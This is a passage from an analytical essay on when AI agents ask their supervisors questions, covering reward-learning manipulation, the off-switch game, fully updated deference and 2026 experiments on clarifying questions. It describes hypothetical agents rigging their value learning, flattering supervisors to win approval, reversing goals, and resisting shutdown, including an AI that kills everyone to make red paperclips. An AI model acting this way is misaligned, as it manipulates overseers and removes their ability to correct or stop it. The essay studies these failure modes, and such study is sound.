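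At the same weight, the agent begins to obey a "no" voluntarily. Draining against her wishes is worth −20w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 30w, which is less than the 4 for going round once w exceeds 0.2. A binding answer leaves an agent that would obey it anyway no worse off, so Good's theorem holds again. The agent therefore avoids informative questions only if its objective is wrong enough that it would disobey the answer if it could.

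A bonus that ignores a question's content does less harm if the agent otherwise shares the supervisor's values. After asking A, such an agent would go round the wetland and score 4 + b. After asking B, it would score 8.2 + b, so it prefers B unless asking B reduces its score by at least 4.2 more than asking A does. If every question earns the bonus, the agent then also asks A, C and the question about lane markings, and it asks empty questions on roads where no answer could matter. The supervisor gets the right road but loses a lot of time answering.

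If the agent shares her values and gets no such bonus, it has no reason to perform the ritual, so it skips A and asks B whenever the answer is worth the trouble of asking. *Reward function learning* describes such an agent, a robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash. The owner's wish is already settled, and the robot can discover but not change it. The robot goes to the owner, asks, and then does the job the owner chose.

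Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, defended a broader class of designs in the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI play a game in which both try to maximise the person's reward function, which the AI does not know at the start. Shah argued that an AI with an optimal policy for this game might learn the wrong preferences if the game misrepresented how people behave, but would not deliberately rig its own learning. The game has one true reward function throughout, so the AI can't expect any of its actions to move its beliefs about that function in a particular direction.

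Another participant in these debates found only two ways to construct an agent that reasons by the rules of probability and still manipulates what people tell it. The designers could dictate how the agent must update on what it observes, or they could make the person's preferences depend on the agent's actions. The participant doubted that designers would do either. *Reward functions and updating* replies that designs that look harmless can have this fault. For example, an agent that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates according to what the programmer says looks like an ordinary learner, but it can rig the result.

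Armstrong's remedy removes the advantage of not hearing an unwelcome answer. He requires that no action, including staying silent, change the agent's expected probability that any given set of values is correct. An agent that expects the answer "cake" must then already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

He adds that this must hold given any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it chooses. If a reliable source told it that the right thing to value is the harder one to make, its expected score would fall from 1.5 to 1. The agent would then have a reason not to listen, but a check on the overall odds would miss this because cake and death would still be equally likely. Under the full condition, the agent gains nothing by refusing to listen. In the road example, an agent that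 meets this condition and foresees a "no" about the wetland would go round it whether or not it asks.

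## Answers that give permission and answers that give information

An agent that foresees a "no" and would go round the wetland anyway has no motive to avoid the question, but no obvious motive to ask it either. Whether that matters depends on whether the answer is meant to give the agent information or permission. An answer that the agent can predict may be useless as information and still be necessary as permission. Armstrong and a commenter encountered this difference in 2018, in the discussion under *Reward function learning*.

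### A proposal to ask only valuable questions

The commenter wanted to separate learning what people value from acting in the world. One part of the AI, the value module, would learn from situations that a person had scored for how good they were. Its conclusions would depend only on those scores, just as Netflix can't use someone's Blockbuster rentals to recommend films unless it has the rental data.

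Armstrong replied that there is no fact about the universe called "our preferences" for such a module to find. He wrote that when an AI asks someone what she prefers, the AI learns about her preferences, she learns about them too, and she forms new ones. Nobody can cleanly separate these effects. People need to form new preferences because their existing ones are so messy and incomplete, but an AI could use the same process to manipulate them. Armstrong saw no clear line between manipulating a person and helping her sort out what she wants.

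The commenter agreed that people must be free to form new preferences, but saw no need for the value module to predict them. The module could act on its best current guess and adjust when people's preferences changed. It would help people sort out their preferences, without pushing them, by requesting the labels with the highest value of information.

Armstrong thought this could be extremely manipulative. Suppose some series of questions would probably lead to the conclusion that the person wants the AI to lobotomise her into a drugged pleasure maximiser and never change her back. Because that conclusion would transform what the AI does, he took the series to have maximal value of information, so the AI would seek it out.

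The commenter answered that if the AI already knows how a person will reply, asking her has little value. An agent that expects its questions to convince it of something should be convinced already. The commenter then went through what the AI might believe about lobotomy:

- **It thinks people almost certainly don't want it.** A "yes" is so unlikely that the question is worth little. The AI doesn't ask, and it doesn't lobotomise anyone.
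- **It is unsure.** The question is worth a lot, and people should want the AI to ask before it acts. It may ask about the version of lobotomy they are most likely to accept, which the commenter didn't consider a serious problem.
- **It is nearly sure that people want it.** The AI sees no need to ask, and "we have lost". The commenter regarded keeping the AI out of this state as the main challenge for the proposal.

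The first case needs a small qualification, because an unlikely answer can be very valuable if enough depends on it, as with the night foreman at the tunnel. But an AI that asks questions for that reason does no harm unless they also change people's minds.

The commenter also proposed a remedy for that danger. The part of the AI that keeps score would always predict that no series of questions would change an outcome's score on average, so the AI could not plan to manipulate anyone. But its questions could still sway people unintentionally. If a question is worded so badly that most people say yes to it, an AI that ignores the wording will take their answers at face value.

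Armstrong replied that foreseeable answers were the entire problem if the designers had programmed "ask a human" as an endorsement of the AI's chosen path and not as a genuine need for information. Such an AI asks in order to get the "yes" that permits it to act, so the commenter's argument, which is correct for an agent that asks in order to find out, doesn't apply to it.

The road example shows how much giving permission can differ from giving information. Suppose an agent shares its supervisor's values and can ask her whether it may drain the wetland, with no downside to asking. One rule lets the agent drain the wetland whenever it thinks that is best, while another requires her to say yes first.

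| Chance that she says yes | Worth of asking if the agent may drain without her "yes" | Worth of asking if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 0.24 | 5.94 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 |

Up to 80%, an agent that couldn't ask would go round under either rule, so the columns match. Above 80%, an agent that is free to drain would drain without asking, so the answer is worth less to it as her "yes" becomes more predictable. An agent that needs permission gains 6 points from every "yes", so it gains more by asking as "yes" becomes more predictable.

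The agent with the faulty objective also gains 6 points from a "yes" under the stricter rule, so it will ask about the wetland even though it doesn't care what she thinks. It also has an incentive to flatter her, since wording that raises the chance of a "yes" from 70% to 95% gains it another 1.5 points on average. An agent that shares her values and only wants to know her opinion gains nothing by coaxing her into a "yes".

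### Hearing an answer and knowing it

Armstrong's agent that kills three people to avoid hearing the word "cake" treats an answer as an endorsement, although its designers meant it to learn. His *Cake, or death!* gives the formula behind this behaviour. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_w p(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × p(C(u) | w)

Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, u is a utility function the agent is considering, and C(u) is the claim that u is the correct one. The last factor, p(C(u) | w), contains everything about how the agent learns its values.

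This problem has three worlds. In w₁ the agent asks, the programmer says "cake", and cake is certainly right. In w₂ the agent asks, the programmer says "death", and death is certainly right. In w₃ the agent doesn't ask, and cake and death are still equally likely to be right. An agent that foresees "cake" scores 1 in w₁ and 1.5 in w₃. If it doesn't ask, it is still in w₃, even though it knows what the programmer would say.

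A reader objected that an agent with this knowledge has enough evidence to conclude that it is in w₁. The reply was that an agent that never asks is in w₃, whatever it knows. The reader took a possible world to describe what would happen under each of the agent's strategies. Then there is one world where the programmer would say "cake" if asked and another where the programmer would say "death". The agent can know which one it is in without asking, which seems to remove the problem. So the fault arises because the designer tied the correct values to what the programmer has said instead of what the programmer would say.

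Armstrong calls his remedy "conservation of expected correctness". For every action a and every utility function u, it requires that

E[p(C(u) | a)] = p(C(u))

Not asking counts as an action, so killing scores 0 for an agent that foresees the answer "cake", whether or not it asks. Another reader suggested applying this by calculating how probable each utility function would be after asking, and using the same probabilities when the agent doesn't ask. That is harder with several advisers who might disagree, because the agent must predict what all of them would say.

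### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, which Armstrong wrote with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, explores that difficulty using the example of a child choosing a career. The child can become a banker, which earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, or a doctor, which earns 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

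A child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable because the average reward function the child learns depends on what it does. A process is unriggable if, at every point, that average is the same for every policy.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say either word, independently of the other. The child expects even odds whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. The child's choice of parent still matters, because in one of the four possible worlds the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and there the child's career depends on whom it asks.

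To exclude this as well, the process has to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward function is fixed by the environment alone and the agent can only discover it. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each environment μ such that

P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

No such probabilities exist for the child with the independent parents. Since either parent's answer settles the matter, banking must be right in every world where the mother would say "banker", and medicine must be right in every world where the father would say "doctor". In the world where they disagree, both would have to be right. If the parents always agree, there is no conflict, and the child only learns which world it is in by asking either of them.

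This exposes a gap in the commenter's remedy. If no series of questions can be expected to change the score, the process is unriggable, as Armstrong pointed out, but the agent may still be able to influence it. In his post's example, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The odds are even in both cases, so the robot may ask the infant if that is more convenient. In a more extreme example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess. The agent is supposed to win, but before the toss it can reverse its goal so that it will want its opponent to win. The probability that it will want White to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

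The forum bot that gives users the password also rigs what it learns, since a correct password then shows only that the user can read. A supervisor's approval has the same weakness if the agent has told her what to say.

### Questions asked for the record

The paper also includes an agent that asks a question even though it already knows the answer. The researchers modeled the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away in the other direction. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

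In one version, the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother, hears "banker", walks back and takes the money, for a total of 9.5. It could have taken the money at once for 9.9, but until a parent has spoken, it gives banking and medicine equal weight and so values that option at only 4.9. It goes to its mother because its learning rule requires the word "banker" in its history, even though it learns nothing from the walk. It avoids its father because he would say something else.

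In another version, where the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", it asks neither. It takes the money and credits itself with 4.9, although it has earned −0.1 by the reward function that either parent would have named. The same learning rule therefore leads the agent to ask a pointless question when it expects a welcome answer, and to ask nothing when it doesn't. The experiment shows what such a rule rewards, but it is not evidence that systems in use behave this way, because the agent had only a few dozen states to learn about and the researchers built in the rule that it exploited.

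Their remedy uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. They compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise what someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it must maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, it again can't influence its goal, because it can't learn anything about that other course of events from what it writes.

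On the grid, the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever its mother would say if it went straight to her. When it knows she would say "banker", it takes the money and scores 9.9. When it knows she would say "doctor", it fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. When it doesn't know, it asks her, even though its father is closer. The ordinary agent asks the father in that case and averages 5.2 by its own measure, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. But if the mother is the real authority, the ordinary agent averages only 2.45, because the father is wrong half the time.

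So the counterfactual agent asks the right person when it needs to know something, and never asks for show or asks anyone whose answer it can predict. But this remedy doesn't guarantee that the agent is learning the right thing. Armstrong points out that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is also uninfluenceable, as is a goal that never changes. The paper adds that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

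### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for how quickly an agent's reason to ask disappears as it learns. A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

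If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting for her decision is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without her decision, the robot can get only max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer to her is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because the robot learns from the supervisor's decision whether U is above or below zero, and free information never has negative value. In the road example, going round is worth 0, and draining is worth +6 if the supervisor doesn't mind and −24 if she does. With a 30% chance that she minds, E[max(U, 0)] is 4.2 and E[U] is −3, so Δ is 4.2, the same value found earlier for the answer about the wetland.

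The incentive shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain, and it can shrink fast. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about 0.083. Halving the standard deviation cuts Δ to about 0.004.

A person who makes mistakes can push the incentive below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and had better not offer her a big red off switch. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

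Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more to her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

Suppose the road-building agent's supervisor gives the wrong answer one time in 20. When the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that she minds, waiting for her answer is still worth 3.63. When it thinks the chance is 1%, waiting is worth 5.63 and draining at once is worth 5.70. A robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a game in which the person first communicates her preferences and the robot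 estimates her utilities from them. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that gets a noisy estimate of what each customer wants, and varied its uncertainty. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and this loss of value was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

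### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. This possibility is central to an objection that Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its goal may let people shut it down because they know more about the goal than it does. But it would serve that goal better by staying on, learning everything it can from watching them, and then pursuing the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down now.

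*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, and argue that they would fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

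From the AI's point of view, its question was not a ritual, because it didn't know the answer, the answer had a high value of information for its goal, and it acted on what it heard. But judged by the values of the people it asked, the question was as empty as the one about the colour of the road signs. Choosing questions by their value of information protects people only if the calculation uses those people's values.

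Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, disputed the objection. He argued that the AI starts with weak beliefs about what people want and gradually improves them, acting cautiously and asking permission while it can still learn more. It would announce its plan and let people switch it off unless it was already certain what they would decide, in which case it would be indifferent between asking and acting. If it plans to keep observing and this is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to object to. If harm is possible, the AI can't be certain that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

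Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of getting it, which happens well before it is certain, and that it can predict when this will happen. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from what they really value.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He argued that a small error would do little damage, since an AI whose goal was 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. The essay maintains that an AI with such an error would resist shutdown just as the paperclip maker does. Both claims could be true, because an AI might refuse to be switched off and still do people a lot of good if its error was as small as Russell supposes. The essay concludes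 that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct.

They largely agree that an agent that asks only for information has no reason to ask once it expects to learn nothing more. This can be harmless when the agent really does know best. For example, parents who want only what is good for their toddler won't obey her when she says in a rage that she wishes they were dead. But an agent that is confident in a badly mistaken model of its supervisor also stops asking, and from the outside its silence looks the same as that of an agent with an excellent model.

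### Reasons to ask when the answer is known

Given the indifference Russell describes, a designer can require an agent to ask its supervisor even when the agent is certain what she will say and trusts her judgement, because the agent loses only time by asking. But if asking takes any time at all, an agent that cares only about information will skip it, so it needs a reason to ask other than what it would learn.

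Permission is one reason to ask a question whose answer is predictable. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her, because her "yes" gives the surgeon permission to operate. If a correct prediction were enough, anyone who knew her well enough could consent on her behalf without telling her.

The cake-or-death agent fails as a learner because it responds only to hearing an answer, even when it already knows what the answer would be. A system that handles permission should work this way. The danger comes from what the agent is allowed to do without asking. Suppose it may kill only after the programmer has said "death". If it foresees "cake" and doesn't ask, the best it can do is bake a cake, which it values at 0.5 under its undecided values. If it asks, the cake is worth 1, so it asks and doesn't kill anyone.

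The supervisor may also care about having a say. Suppose being consulted about her wetland is worth 2 points to her, whatever happens to it afterwards. Asking is then worth 2 points even if the agent is certain of her answer, so the question isn't empty. A calculation that compared only the two routes would leave out this value. Being asked may also lead her to think about the wetland for the first time, the third effect Armstrong listed. The agent may have correctly predicted what she would say after thinking about it, but she won't get to do that thinking if the agent never asks.

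Accountability is another reason to ask. If she says yes, there is a record of who approved the draining and what the agent told her beforehand. If she says no, anyone can compare her answer with what the agent did. If the agent only predicts her answer and acts on it, she has nothing to contest until the wetland is gone. Asking also lets an agent that is wrongly certain of a "yes" discover its mistake while there is still time to change the route.

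These reasons don't justify question A. The agent had to meet the safety code whatever the supervisor said, so her "yes" didn't permit anything new. The question also gave her no say over draining the wetland, and nobody could later cite her answer as approval for it.

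## What experiments with question-asking language models show

Question A did nothing except satisfy the rule. Language models often ask similar questions, even when nobody has told them to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for a user simulated by another language model. The user leaves some requirements unstated, and the agent can discover them by asking. Of the agents' 609 questions, only 24% were about an unstated requirement. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

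Most of the agents also rarely asked questions. They failed to ask mostly on tasks that involve finding information, where only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Asking didn't reliably help. Across attempts at the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse.

A user who wants to review the agent's plan before it acts imposes a small consultation requirement. The agents asked questions in 78% of these cases, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A user can give permission by confirming a plan, so these questions weren't necessarily empty. But they protect the user only if the agent asks about the part of the plan she would object to.

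*LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, removes information from a task and classifies a question as unnecessary if it asks about something that remains. This definition would include question A if the agent's instructions mentioned the safety code. It would also include a last check before an irreversible step that the instructions already describe, even though that check might be well worth making.

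### Generic questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that models default to "generic, safe questions" that provide little information unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. Their own experiments are better evidence for this than the two papers they cite, which, judging by their titles, are about using language models to grade other models' output, not about how models ask questions.

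The experiments use a customer-service agent that handles vague requests from customers of an online shop and an airline. Each time the agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, a small second model called the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question. Training rewards the clarifier according to how much the exchange raises the probability that the model assigns to the customer's true goal.

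In one case, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. If the clarifier asks whether she still wants the exchange, she says yes and the reward is −0.05, because her reply adds words but no information. If it asks how she would like to pay, she gives her gift card number and the reward is 0.65.

This reward doesn't account for permission. Deng and colleagues also describe an agent that broke the airline's policy by upgrading a passenger's cabin before she had explicitly confirmed the upgrade. The agent should have asked her to confirm, but if her "yes" only repeated her request, the question would probably have earned a negative reward too.

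Early in the project, the simulated customer was so cooperative that she revealed the next part of her hidden goal when the clarifier asked whether she had any additional information to provide. The clarifier soon learned to ask such vague questions over and over, which earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex cases. The researchers then trained it with a stricter customer, who answered vague questions with "No, that's all."

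Training can therefore push a model towards a question that fits every situation, as the argument about learned habits predicted, but the cause was different. The vague questions worked because an unrealistically helpful customer answered them with real information, and the clarifier had no unwelcome answer to avoid.

The final results, averaged over the shop and the airline, show how little the number of questions reveals about their usefulness:

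| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained to ask questions that another model rates highly | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |
| None, but the customer explains everything at the start | 0 | 18.0% |

The untrained clarifier asked the most questions, and the agent did slightly worse with it than with no clarifier. Training the clarifier on another model's ratings made the agent do even worse, so a judge can rate questions highly even when they don't help. The differences are small, and the airline test had only 50 tasks. Even an agent that had all the information at the start failed 82% of the time, so missing information caused few of the failures. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

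### Measuring what a reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models with a method called CIGAsk, which scores each question by its counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation with the reply removed)

P is the probability of the correct answer to the user's original request, according to a copy of the model that training never changes. The measure is counterfactual because it compares the real conversation with one in which the user never replied. Both include the model's question, so any difference in P comes from the reply.

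If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A reply that anybody could have predicted leaves the probability at 0.2, so the gain is 0. A misleading reply makes the gain negative. CIGAsk limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the model in the first example would receive 0.42 for its question.

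An agent can estimate ordinary information gain before asking a question. The counterfactual version scores the actual reply, and only someone who knows the correct answer can calculate it. It also ignores the stakes, so a reply that doubles the probability of the correct answer scores 0.69 however much harm a mistake would cause.

One of the test questions asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table that comes with it has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained without CIGAsk asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant. The user said 2019, and the model answered correctly.

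CIGAsk also has a bonus that depends on whether the model asks a question, regardless of the question's content. If the user's request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least one question and loses 0.3 for asking none. If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking. Apart from the penalty for asking about clear requests, this resembles a consultation requirement that can be met by asking any question.

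To find out what the information measure contributes, Li and colleagues trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, using only the bonus and the accuracy of its final answers. It asked about as often as the same model trained with the full method, but its accuracy after asking was nearly zero, compared with 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the same change lowered accuracy after asking by much less, from 0.77 to 0.70. Each figure comes from a single training run.

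Of these experiments, the small-model one comes closest to ritual consultation. When given a bonus for asking, the model kept asking questions but gained almost nothing from them. Because it was also rewarded for correct answers, it had no incentive to ask bad questions, so the result is evidence of a lack of skill rather than strategy.

Dropping the bonus but keeping the information measure cut the share of ambiguous requests that the larger model asked about from 87% to 17%. Its attempts to ask also became about twice as likely to fail. In one common failure, it wrote a question and then made up a plausible reply without waiting for the user.

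An untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.18 on the financial questions when it always asked a question before answering, and 0.31 when it answered at once. Only 16% of those questions are ambiguous. On another set, where 79% are ambiguous, always asking did slightly better than never asking.

### Asking only when the answer is worth it

An agent can also estimate the value of a question before asking it. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed for this purpose, needs no training. At each turn it works as follows:

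1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts some questions. For each question, it simulates the reply that a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the weights, and estimates how good its plan would then be for the user.
3. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
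4. If the best question comes out ahead of acting now, the agent asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

A road-building agent would need forecasts like the simulated replies in step 2 to find harmless questions. REVOIR uses these forecasts to help because it scores plans by the user's wishes. The same procedure would pick question A if it used the road-building agent's faulty score and added a bonus for asking.

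The researchers tested REVOIR on household tasks in a simulated home. The agent might have to make an omelette without knowing in advance that the user wants non-dairy milk or likes drinks served first. The researchers gave some versions of REVOIR examples of what users in a known group prefer. The table shows the share of preferences that each agent satisfied, for that group and for new users.

| Agent | Questions per task | Known users | New users |
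|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | about 10 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always asks | about 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR without examples | about 2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with examples | about 2 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Knows all the preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

When given examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned agent by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the agent that always asked by about 6 points, but that lead depends on the examples, which for the known users included those users' own preferences. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, while asking 2 questions instead of 22.

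Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared value of information directly with information gain, on ambiguous factual questions. They built a second version of REVOIR that seeks only to reduce its uncertainty about what the user means. With a small model and the most generous limits on conversation length, that version asked 9.1 questions on average and scored 0.536 for correctness. The original asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The gap in correctness is narrow, but the extra questions clearly bought nothing. (An agent that took a majority vote among 20 attempts at each step scored slightly higher than either, at 0.564, but had to process more than three times as much text as REVOIR.)

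When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions and relied on the corrections. That makes sense for factual questions, but correcting an agent afterwards is of little use to its supervisor when the agent has done something irreversible, such as destroying a wetland.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar method on four tasks: guessing an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, diagnosing a disease, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and buying a product from an incomplete description. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. Their method, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the fixed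 numbers and thresholds for each condition.

The stakes also affected how long the agent kept asking questions. Making a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and in the diagnosis task the agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold would have stopped.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the combined animal and disease game, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96 when it could have scored 0 by saying nothing, so it must have overestimated the value of some answers. It relied on probabilities from a language model, which Dong and colleagues found were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

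Dong and colleagues supplied the possible questions in advance so they could study when an agent should ask without also testing how well it words questions. An agent with a fixed list can still choose a poor question, but it can't invent one about the safety code.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Many agents have no explicit method for valuing questions. They write out their reasoning and then either ask or act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that such agents asked less when they reasoned more on the ambiguous factual questions, although one might expect longer reasoning to reveal more gaps in their knowledge. With reasoning effort set above "low", agents based on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the extra effort went into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

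When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered more than one interpretation in a single reply by listing the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent can't always cover several interpretations when it has to act, because it can't both drain the wetland and go round it.

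### Users played by language models

In the tests of REVOIR, CIGAsk and the customer-service clarifier, language models played the users. The researchers gave REVOIR's simulated user the exact intended meaning of each factual question and set it to give its most probable reply every time. A real person might misread a clarifying question, change her mind or have no view until someone asks. Simulated users may therefore be easier to predict than people, which would make a method that relies on simulated replies look better than it is.

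Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user in two ways. First, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. This shows that people and the simulated user often agree about answers, but not that people would have replied to the agent's questions in the same way. In the second check, the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of the questions, with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well, but its user was still a language model with a fixed intention. The researchers call tests with real users an important next step.

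Simulated users can also answer erratically. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of their answers contradicted the task, and agents that received such answers scored about half as well as the others. When Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with a weak model as the user, overall accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.68. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, that user's reply was consistent with its own intention only once.

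### The missing experiment

REVOIR and the other methods that calculate or learn the value of a question are all designed to serve the user, so none of them gives an agent a reason to avoid a useful answer. A test of strategic ritual consultation would need an agent that must consult someone, seeks something that person might refuse, and can choose its own questions. A single search of arXiv, the main archive for AI preprints, found no such experiment in October 2026, but it may have missed one.

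Most of what such an experiment needs is already available. A researcher could give REVOIR the road-building agent's score, add a bonus for each question, and count how often it asks about the wetland. But if a language model played the supervisor, the agent might find harmless questions more easily than with a person. The experiment would then show what an agent does when it can predict the answers well, but not how well it could predict a human supervisor's answers.

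## What an observer can learn from the record of questions and answers

A researcher running that experiment would know the agent's objective, because she would have written it. An outside observer of a system in use may have only a log of the questions, the answers, when each was given and what the agent did afterwards. Often there isn't even a log. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

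An observer with a log can check how predictable the answers were, how often the person approved, when the agent asked, and whether it asked about the choice that mattered. An observer relying on any one of these measures could mistake a ritual for a real consultation, and with most of them could also make the opposite mistake.

### How surprising the answers were

If the agent already knows the answers to its questions, somebody else may be able to guess them. An observer can test this by asking an independent forecaster, either a person or another model, to give a probability for every possible answer to each question before seeing the real one. The surprise of an answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. A "yes" rated at 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one rated at 99.9% has about 0.001 bits. If the average surprise over the whole log is close to zero,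 an outsider could have filled in the answers without consulting anyone.

Measuring how much the recorded answers vary amounts to calculating answer entropy after the event, and it has the same faults. It gives a high score to trivial questions, such as those about the colour of the road signs, and a low score to questions for the night foreman at the tunnel, whose predictable answer is worth having because on rare occasions he uses his veto.

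A forecaster may also know much less than the agent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether someone will let an AI assistant share a piece of personal data. They put imagined requests to 205 people and kept only the firm answers, "always share" and "never share". Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model predicted 66.9% of the answers correctly, slightly worse than the 69% it would have scored by guessing "share" every time. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with one to four earlier decisions, and to 85.1% with the full history of four to sixteen. An agent that has worked for the supervisor for a year has a long history to go on, while an auditor's forecaster may have none, so the agent may have fully expected an answer that surprises the forecaster.

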